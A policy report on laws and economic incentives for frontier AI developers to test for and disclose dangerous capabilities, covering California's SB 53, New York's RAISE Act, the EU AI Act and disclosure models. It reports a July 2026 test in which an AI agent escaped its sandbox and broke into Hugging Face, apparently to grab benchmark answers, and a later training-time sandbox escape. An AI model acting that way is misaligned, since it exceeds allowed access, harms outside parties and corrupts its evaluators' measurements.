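# Incentives for AI developers to test frontier systems and report dangerous capabilities

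## Dangerous-capability tests, the bodies that receive the results, and the duties already in law

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, when connected to other programs, carry out long sequences of actions on a computer with little supervision. Some of the same skills could contribute to mass harm, which makes them dangerous capabilities. A model that explains virology to a student might also help somebody make a biological weapon, and a model that finds bugs in code might break into a hospital's network. Laws and company policies focus mostly on three dangerous capabilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out cyberattacks without human direction; and escaping the developer's control.

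Developers train models on very large data sets instead of programming each skill, so they find out what a model can do largely by trying it. A dangerous-capability test is a structured attempt to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, and how strong that ability is. The company that built the model usually runs the test, holds the result, decides what to do about it, and bears the cost if the result delays a release. Governments have begun to limit that freedom, by statute in California and the European Union and by agreement elsewhere. Incentives have to cover whatever those duties leave voluntary, because nobody needs to reward a company for something it must do anyway.

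### One test from start to finish

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of its models' hacking ability that went badly wrong and so left an unusually full public record.

Testers start with a specific threat because a category like "cyber risk" is too broad to measure. They decide who the attacker would be and which part of the attack the model would make easier. Here they tested whether an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, could find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software.

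Testers then need tasks that resemble the threat but can be run safely. OpenAI used ExploitGym, in which agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no route to the outside. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes ExploitGym as a benchmark, or standard set of scored tasks, for identifying and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Biological threats are harder to imitate safely, because testers cannot let a volunteer grow a pathogen to see whether the model helps. They instead use substitutes such as written questions about laboratory problems, or trials in which some volunteers plan a harmless procedure with the model and others without it.

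The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out the most a model can do. A model sold to the public will often refuse to write an attack, and a refusal reveals little about whether it could. So testers may remove some safeguards, supply tools, train the model further or let it try many times. According to OpenAI's later account, the July test used several models, chiefly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. A low score at this stage is always ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

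The developer compares the evidence with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI set thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 version had two levels for cyber capability. A model reached "High" if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It reached "Critical" if, among other routes, it could produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Because these thresholds are written descriptions and a benchmark gives a percentage, somebody has to judge whether a score means that a model has reached one. Solving seven practice tasks in ten, for example, does not settle whether a model could break into a well-defended power company.

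The developer then decides how to proceed. Under the 2025 framework, a model rated "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needed them during development. A developer can also restrict who gets the model, postpone the release or test again. It usually reports the outcome in a system card, which it publishes with the model to describe the tests and safeguards.

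In OpenAI's July run, an agent found a route out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. They believed the agent had inferred that the site might hold the benchmark's reference solutions and had gone after those instead of solving the assigned problem. A score earned that way would be a poor measure of ability, but the break-in was direct evidence of what the models could do.

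That episode was both an incident and evidence of a capability, and the law treats the two very differently. An incident happens on a particular date and perhaps has a victim. A developer may discover a model's dangerous capability months before any incident, or without one ever happening.

### Who receives the results

Four public authorities matter most. Two can only ask, one can only receive, and the European one can demand.

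| Oversight body | Where it sits | What it may ask for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026) | US Department of Commerce | Access to models for testing, if the developer agrees |
| AI Security Institute | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Access to models for testing, if the developer agrees |
| AI Office | European Commission | Documents, incident reports and access to a model for evaluation, backed by fines |
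| Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | California governor's office | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |

The American and British testers have technical staff but no statutory power to require a test. By contrast, developers are legally required to file reports with Cal OES, California's disaster agency. It now runs a portal for submitting reports confidentially, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the California statute gives the agency no right to order a test, examine a model or demand the data behind a summary.

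### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces its text. The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

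The statute's central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

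A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches this risk, including how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risk from models it runs internally. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

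Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information satisfies the duty. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

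A large developer must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, including models it never releases. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them.

For incidents the deadlines are short. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

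- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

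The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about risk and breaches of the company's own framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

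Employees are the remaining source of information. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The weak point is that "covered employee" includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to see a result has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. *California AI Law Created Illusion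 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

SB 53 makes testing compulsory only indirectly. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and has developers explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks." Once a company has written a test into its framework, skipping the test is a violation. A framework in which the company promised nothing would be hard to reconcile with the list of required topics and embarrassing to publish, but a company that promised only a thin test would probably comply.

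The duty to report a capability has even more gaps, and it depends on the model's stage of development or use. Suppose a test shows that a new model can guide a layperson through making a nerve agent. If the company releases the model, it must include a summary of that result in the transparency report. If the company uses the model internally and assesses the risk of doing so, it must send a summary to Cal OES within about three months. If the company discovers the capability during training and shelves the model, the act contains no express duty to tell anyone. The same is true if researchers find the capability only after release, through better elicitation, because the next transparency report is not due until the company releases a new or substantially modified model. Under the ban on misleading statements, the company could not safely keep assuring customers that the model was harmless,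 but it could stay silent.

California's legislators had considered a stricter rule. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, committee amendments to an earlier version would have required developers to disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds and to document what they did in response. The enacted text does not expressly require either.

### The first year of the California law

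SB 53's incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, although it was the obvious first case for them. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the hack fell short of the reporting threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) summarized the threshold as covering only deaths, injuries and materialized catastrophic risks. That summary omits a model's deception of its developer, which can be reportable without any injury. Such deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk," and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

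In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to International Business Times UK, he alleged in the complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators of more than 80. He also cited a September episode in which an agent escaped its sandbox during training and the run continued for two hours after OpenAI had detected the behavior. No court has tested these allegations, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. If the figures are accurate, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents by questioning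 OpenAI as the company had reported publicly. The claims described in the coverage rest on older public nuisance and unfair competition law, not on SB 53.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted something similar. It argued that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper is advocacy by an opponent, written before the act took effect, but the statute's text supports its point about verification.

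The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published a more sympathetic assessment in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report with Scott Singer as lead writer and twelve co-authors, treats the act as a way to produce evidence. On this view, companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while the act gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report considers the act's modest demands deliberate, because legislators who fix detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones, and the disclosures should show what better rules would look like.

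The argument depends on checking, which is its less developed half. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In their account, the state also still faces basic design choices, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The contributors are close to the subject, as the report discloses. One has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. Official data could settle some of this, but Cal OES is not required to produce its first anonymized summary of incidents until January 2027.

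California's Government Operations Agency published a report on November 16 recommending stricter rules, which would bind no one until the legislature acts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends mandatory testing by independent auditors, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, so the state could learn of a capability without waiting for an incident.

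### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, has been enacted but is not yet in force as of December 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended act closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments changed the test for identifying large developers from computing power to revenue.

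New York gives developers less time than California does to report incidents. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which the law firm wrote before the governor signed the amendments. Penalties run up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue. New York appears to follow California in requiring companies to publish and keep to a safety protocol of their own design, and in starting the reporting deadline from an incident rather than a test result. New York has more room than California to tighten its rules without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points to the broad rulemaking power that the amended act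 gives the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar law that adds outside audits.

European law goes further on both counts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model belongs to its category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The act does not list which tests to run. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

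The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that details how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta did not, and so must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess the risks of cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident ranges from two days, for grave disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. Before putting a model on the European market, signatories must also send the AI Office a report with the evaluation results and their reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable, and they must update it if later findings undermine those reasons. This requirement comes closer than anything in American law to a duty to report a capability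 when no incident has occurred, but it applies to models bound for the market and largely leaves out those a company keeps for its own research.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The AI Office may also demand documents. If these are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation, it may evaluate the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

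### What the developer still decides

The law mostly leaves the timing of reports to the company. SB 53's public disclosures are due at release, and the European model report is due before a model goes on the market. Training and internal experiments can run for months before either deadline, and the July break-in happened during that period. OpenAI itself has since asked California to amend the act to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

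California also lets the developer set, and later change, the threshold its model must not exceed without safeguards. A company whose new model exceeds a threshold can publish a revised framework with a higher threshold and a justification. It stays within the law as long as it follows the version in force and does not mislead anyone about the risk. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own commitments, its lawyers have some reason to keep those commitments vague.

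Developers can also choose how much detail to report. A "summary" of results can be fifty pages or one paragraph, and the one-paragraph version may leave out the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the score that would have worried the testers. Those details are most of what an outsider needs to judge the conclusion.

Testing effort is the hardest thing for a statute to regulate. Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model, one for an afternoon with a standard prompt and the other for a month with custom tools and further training, and both can truthfully report that they tested for the capability. The European code calls for a serious effort to elicit a model's capabilities, and the AI Office can check by running its own evaluation. No public body in the United States can require that check, so how hard anyone looks for a dangerous capability depends on what the company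 expects to gain or lose if one is found.

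## Why a developer may test too little or keep the results to itself

A company deciding whether to run a dangerous-capability test can compare its expected costs with and without the test. The test itself costs money. If it reveals a dangerous capability, the company also pays for safeguards and loses sales while it delays the release, but it becomes less likely to pay for a disaster later. The table lists the six quantities in this comparison, with invented values for illustration.

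| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has the capability | 0.1 |
| c | Cost of the test | $5 million |
| D | Cost of delay and safeguards if the test finds the capability | $200 million |
| h | Chance that the capability leads to harm if nobody mitigates it | 0.05 |
| L | Part of the harm that the developer would pay for | $2 billion |
| r | Share of the risk left after mitigation | 0.3 |

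Without the test, the developer expects to pay phL. That is a 10 percent chance that the model has the capability, times a 5 percent chance of harm, times $2 billion, which comes to $10 million. With the test, it pays $5 million for certain and has a 10 percent chance of paying $200 million for delay and safeguards. It also keeps 30 percent of the original $10 million, because safeguards remove only part of the risk. The total is $28 million. In general, the developer tests only if

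c + pD + phrL < phL

In this example, somebody would have to offer it more than $18 million to make testing worthwhile.

A test that loses the developer money can still benefit society. Suppose the total harm would be $20 billion, and the developer would pay only a tenth of it because its money would run out or most victims could not prove which model was involved. Society's expected loss is then $100 million without the test and $55 million with it. The test is worth $45 million to society and costs the developer $18 million, so a government could pay the company any amount between those figures and leave both better off.

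Making the test cheaper would not be enough. Rearranging the inequality shows why:

p[hL(1 − r) − D] > c

Once the developer knows the capability is there, safeguards would save it $70 million in expected payouts and cost it $200 million. The bracket is therefore negative, and the developer would prefer not to test even if somebody else paid the whole testing bill. Testing would be worthwhile for the developer only if D fell below $20 million, or if the developer had to pay more than about $7.1 billion of the $20 billion.

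A developer in this position also has less reason to test a model the more it suspects the model is dangerous. If p is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the reward the developer would need in order to test rises from $18 million to $70 million, and the value of the test to society rises from $45 million to $245 million. The developer's interests and society's are therefore furthest apart for the models that most need testing.

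Nobody has good data for p or h. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of when to release frontier models and disclose the vulnerabilities they find, has a similar problem because its results depend on AI capabilities that nobody can observe in the form the model needs. The researchers used a panel of language models to estimate these capabilities from benchmark evidence. Every panellist ran on GPT-5.1, so none of the assessed models judged itself, but agreement among the panellists is weak evidence. The formula containing p and h is more useful for showing the direction of each quantity's effect than for predicting what a particular company will do.

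### The price of knowing

In the example, a company that could test and then ignore the result would lose only the $5 million. Testing becomes much more expensive when the result creates obligations. A company may then choose not to test, to avoid knowledge that would be costly to have or disclose. This is called strategic ignorance.

Developers have created some of these obligations themselves by promising safeguards for any model that reaches a capability threshold. Such a commitment is valuable once a company has a clear test result, but it also gives the company a reason to avoid getting one, unless its framework requires testing as strictly as it requires safeguards.

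In practice, the developer usually chooses how thoroughly to test, and a weak test can be an attractive compromise. Suppose a quick test costs $1 million and detects the capability only one time in five. The developer's expected cost is then $13.6 million, compared with $28 million for the thorough test and $10 million for no test. The quick test reduces society's expected loss from $100 million to only $91 million, while the thorough test reduces it to $55 million. A reward for merely having tested would therefore lead the developer to choose the quick test.

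Written results can also raise L, because plaintiffs may use them as evidence. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites litigation over tobacco, the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant's medical devices and Ford's cars as examples of the threat of liability for nondisclosure. A company that knew of a danger and said nothing generally looks worse to a jury than one that never knew. If a documented warning doubled the developer's share of the harm to $4 billion, testing in the example would cost $31 million instead of $28 million.

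However, ignorance protects a company only to the extent that courts accept it as a defense. Under negligence law, a company can generally be liable for dangers it should have known about as well as those it did know about, and a plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have run a test that its competitors ran. If skipping the test raised the developer's bill after a disaster from $2 billion to more than $5.6 billion, testing would become the cheaper choice. The effect of keeping records therefore depends on how harshly courts treat a company that knew of a danger compared with one that chose not to test for it.

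### When a rival does not wait

Competition raises D because a customer who cannot get a delayed model may sign with a rival and stay there. If competition doubles D to $400 million, testing costs the developer $48 million and the reward it needs rises to $38 million. Much of the additional loss is not a loss to society, because the rival gains the customer.

A rival that releases a model without testing it can also undo the benefit of another developer's safeguards, because attackers who cannot get help from one model may get it from the other. Suppose so many attackers switch that one developer's safeguards leave 80 percent of society's risk in place instead of 30 percent. Society's expected loss is then $105 million if only that developer tests, slightly more than the $100 million if nobody does.

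But rivalry does not always rule out testing. Suppose that delay costs each of two developers $15 million if the other would also pause, and $200 million if it wouldn't. At the lower figure, testing costs $9.5 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of not testing. Each developer would test if it trusted the other to do the same, but not otherwise. A rule binding both could then produce testing without paying anyone, while a rule binding only one might need a large reward.

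Developers can also wait for each other's results. When one company finds that a certain kind of training gives models a dangerous ability, its competitors learn something about their own models without running the tests themselves. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately exclude this problem from their economic model by assuming that each firm makes a different product. Frontier AI models are similar enough that the problem probably matters for their developers.

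Formal work on AI has paid more attention to how much safety companies provide than to whether they look for danger. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts the technology for a particular use. The companies decide how much to invest in safety and performance, and the regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both. The paper argues that a weak minimum can make things worse. The model helps explain who will pay for safeguards, but it doesn't cover a developer that avoids finding out that it needs them.

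### How far outsiders can read silence

A developer that has tested must still decide whether to publish what it found. A well-known argument in economics implies that it has little choice. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples, and that the seller has counted them and cannot lie on the label. If the label is blank, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three." If the label reads "at least six," they should assume that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven." The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the true number.

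When there are many sellers, the one with the best product discloses its quality first to stand out. The second-best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent, a process called unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on the subject, credits the result to Grossman and to Paul Milgrom, who also published it in 1981. By this reasoning, if a developer says only that its model is below the "Critical" level for cyber capability, careful readers can infer that the model is at "High."

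Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts because investors cannot be sure the managers have any. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral student on the job market. If her CV mentions no response from a journal, employers cannot tell whether the journal rejected her paper, has yet to reply or never received it, so she can leave out a rejection and look the same as a student who has heard nothing.

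A silent AI developer can hide in the same way among developers that never tested. Let s be the level of risk that outsiders infer from silence. Polinsky and Shavell's condition for a stable outcome, in simpler notation, is

s = qm + (1 − q)b

Here q is the share of silent developers that never tested, m is the average risk across all models, and b is the average risk among models whose developers tested, found a risk of s or worse, and kept quiet. The risk outsiders assume has to match the average risk of the silent developers' models. If outsiders assumed a risk lower than s, those models would be more dangerous on average than assumed, and outsiders would have to raise their estimate.

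Suppose that risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that lower scores attract more customers, and that half of all developers test. The equation gives s as about 59. A developer that finds a risk of 40 publishes it, while one that finds 80 stays silent, and customers treat its risk as 59. About 41 percent of the developers that tested hide their results. If 90 percent of developers test, customers infer a risk of 76 from silence, and 24 percent of those that tested still hide their results. Even when 99 percent test, customers infer 91 instead of 100. A small number of untested models can therefore make the most dangerous ones look safer than they are.

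Outsiders could infer more from a developer's silence if they knew whether it had withheld test results or never run the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible clause in contracts between developers and outside evaluators that would give them this information. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement.

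Such a clause might also discourage developers from signing up. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a seller's incentive to test depends partly on being able to hide that it tested. If buyers can always see that a seller took a test, they value the product less whenever no result is disclosed. On average, the seller then gains nothing from testing, so it prefers not to test if doing so costs anything. If buyers cannot see whether the seller tested, it will pay for a test in the hope of a good result, knowing that it can hide a bad one. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that sellers who design their own pass/fail tests make them too easy to pass, and that a regulator could improve the information buyers receive by setting a minimum standard.

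Unravelling also requires buyers to care about the information. Dranove and Jin list among its conditions that buyers will pay for any improvement in quality and correctly interpret silence. Dangerous capabilities don't fit these conditions well because most of the potential victims are not customers. A company that buys an AI coding assistant gains little from knowing that the model cannot help a stranger make a nerve agent, and it may even prefer a model that is better at finding security flaws. Regulators, insurers and investors are more likely to have reason to treat silence as bad news, but their reactions may cost the developer less than losing customers would.

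A frank disclosure may also hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why cigarette makers did not advertise which brands were less harmful, since the comparison would have reminded smokers that every brand was dangerous. An AI developer that published a detailed finding about biological weapons might likewise prompt legislators to ask about every developer's models, including its own next one.

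Selective disclosure is common in other markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how hidden information affects AI adoption, notes that makers of healthier foods tend to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often don't. Mandatory labels make the bad attributes visible. According to the study, AI suppliers can similarly highlight favourable benchmarks and say less about safety risks. The comparison is only rough, because food makers generally know their ingredients already, whereas a developer may have to spend months finding out what its model can do. A disclosure rule can affect whether it tries to find out.

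### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that requiring companies to publish their test results could lead them not to test. In their model, a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

In the simplest case, testing is free and everyone knows it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If disclosure is required, buyers assume that a silent, law-abiding seller has not tested, because it would have had to publish the result. They treat its product as average, so a seller that does not want to risk a bad result can choose not to test.

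Later accounts differ on whether the model assumes that acquiring information is free. Polinsky and Shavell say it does, whereas Dranove and Jin cite the model for the case in which information is costly. In both versions, the law requires a company to disclose what it knows without requiring it to find out. Compulsory testing would close that gap, at least for the required tests.

Polinsky and Shavell model the costly case. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause, and consumers cannot see whether it has done so. Learning is worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure than under compulsory disclosure, because the firm can keep a bad result quiet and because consumers suspect a firm that reports nothing of hiding one. In the earlier illustration, outsiders treat an untested developer as a 59 under voluntary disclosure, but as a 50, the true average, under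 a compulsory rule that everyone obeys. Compulsory disclosure therefore weakens the incentive to test, since it reduces the penalty for not testing and prevents firms from hiding bad results.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. A compulsory rule reveals every bad result that firms hold, while a voluntary rule leads more firms to test and reveals more of the good results. They could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. They expect firms to test too little under compulsory disclosure in most cases, because a firm captures only part of the benefit that its customers get from better information. With a straight-line demand curve, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

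Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In that model, voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Some testing is wasteful because a seller may pay to discover information that changes the price without improving the product. The seller then gains only at the buyer's expense, and the money spent on the test is wasted. Shavell distinguishes this from information that can raise the product's value. A dangerous-capability test mostly provides the second kind, since a developer that finds a problem can add safeguards, so discouraging some of these tests would be a real drawback of mandatory disclosure.

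*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) points out that Shavell's favourable result also requires buyer and seller to know equally little before the seller investigates. If the seller already knows more, compulsory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome. AI developers usually do know more, because before any formal test they have seen what went into the training data, how earlier versions behaved and what their own staff use the model for. A developer that suspects its new model is dangerous can therefore decide not to run tests that might confirm it.

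California's law leaves developers some room to avoid testing, because its duty to report on internal use covers only assessments that exist. However, a company's own published framework limits how much testing it can skip. European law requires evaluation as well as reporting. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports requiring both. They note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find.

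Governments rarely have that much control. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle makers, which must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. A similar list for AI would let developers remain ignorant about everything else, and new models may have abilities that nobody thought to list.

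The authorities must also be able to tell when a company is hiding a result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath, while a private auditor cannot reliably prove that a company does not know something. Cal OES lacks the AI Office's power to demand documents, so it may learn little from a missing summary about whether the company has assessed anything.

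Heavier penalties for hiding results may not make developers disclose more. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes buyers damages if caught concealing an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, made the seller disclose less often. This is probably because buyers will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure if they expect compensation when the seller was hiding something. The result probably does not apply directly to fines on AI developers, because the money goes to the state and gives customers no reason to pay more for a model sold without its test results.

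Penalties for hiding bad results can also discourage companies from publishing good ones. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) found that when companies risk lawsuits for hiding bad news, investors begin to find silence reassuring, so companies gain less by announcing good news and publish less of it. The paper still concludes that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information into financial markets. A regulator that mainly wants to hear about dangers might accept fewer good results in exchange for more bad ones. Outside researchers would lose more, because they also need the results that show no danger to judge whether the tests were any good.

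Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules become equivalent under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. Consumers expect full compensation, so they do not need to know the risk, and the company has reason to learn the risk because it will pay. In the AI example, a developer that would pay the full $20 billion faces the same costs and benefits as society, so it runs the test. The result depends on the company having the money and on victims being able to prove their claims, the two conditions most likely to fail in a catastrophe.

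### Reasons to test anyway

Developers do run dangerous-capability tests, so they must be weighing more than the formula includes. Part of what they spend on testing goes to work they want done anyway. A company selling an AI agent that repairs software needs to know how well it finds flaws, and much of the same work shows how well it could exploit them. This overlap is smaller for biological weapons, where a good test result does little to sell the product.

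Strategic ignorance benefits a company less if outsiders are likely to find the capability anyway. After release, customers, security researchers and criminals all experiment with a model, and the developer cannot stop them from learning what it can do. Suppose there is an even chance that outsiders discover the capability if the model has it, and that withdrawing a model already built into customers' products costs $500 million. This adds $25 million to the expected cost of not testing and makes the $28 million test the cheaper option.

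The 90 percent chance of a clean result also has some value, because such a result might win over a cautious customer, reassure an investor or lower an insurance premium. In the original example, the developer would test if a clean result were worth more than $20 million to it. That is 4 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which California treats a frontier developer as large, so the reward need not be enormous. But the reward must depend on the test being believable, or the developer can get the same benefit from the quick $1 million version.

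Concern for reputation encourages honest reporting only if somebody checks developers' claims. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models commentators who do this, alongside regulators, developers and users. A journalist or outside researcher can damage a developer's reputation by exposing an exaggerated safety claim, but investigating takes time and expertise, and everyone else shares the benefit without doing the work. Concern for reputation probably deters developers from publishing false results more than from skipping tests, because an investigator has much less evidence to examine when no test was run.

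Insurers that cover part of L have a reason to ask for test results before they set a price. But they have no reason to ask about losses that their policies exclude, and they may be unwilling to cover a $20 billion catastrophe. Investors are also at risk, because a disaster could destroy much of the company's value even if the courts awarded modest damages. That loss belongs in L as well. For the most valuable developers, the lost value could exceed the $7.1 billion at which testing pays in the example, although delays would probably also cost them more than $200 million.

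Finally, the people who run and staff these companies may not want to hurt anyone. The formula can include this by counting some of the harm to strangers as the company's own loss. In the example, the developer would test if it gave that harm about 29 percent of the weight it gives to its own money. Employees who take the danger seriously can push the company toward testing by insisting on a test, refusing to work on an untested model or leaving. Researchers can also come across a dangerous ability during ordinary work, which makes it harder for management to avoid knowing about it.

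Most of these pressures are weaker when a company keeps a model for internal use. The company has no customers to reassure about the model, no outside users can discover what it can do, and the few employees with access may be the only people who know it exists. The danger does not fall as much, because an internal model can still escape its developer's control or break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

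## Voluntary government testing and what developers have reported by choice

A government can do some of the testing itself, and its testers may look for dangers that a developer would rather not find. In the United States, they need the developer's consent. President Trump set out the current terms in an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

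### The terms of the American order

The order gave federal departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The order leaves the threshold to this classified process, and officials need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate."

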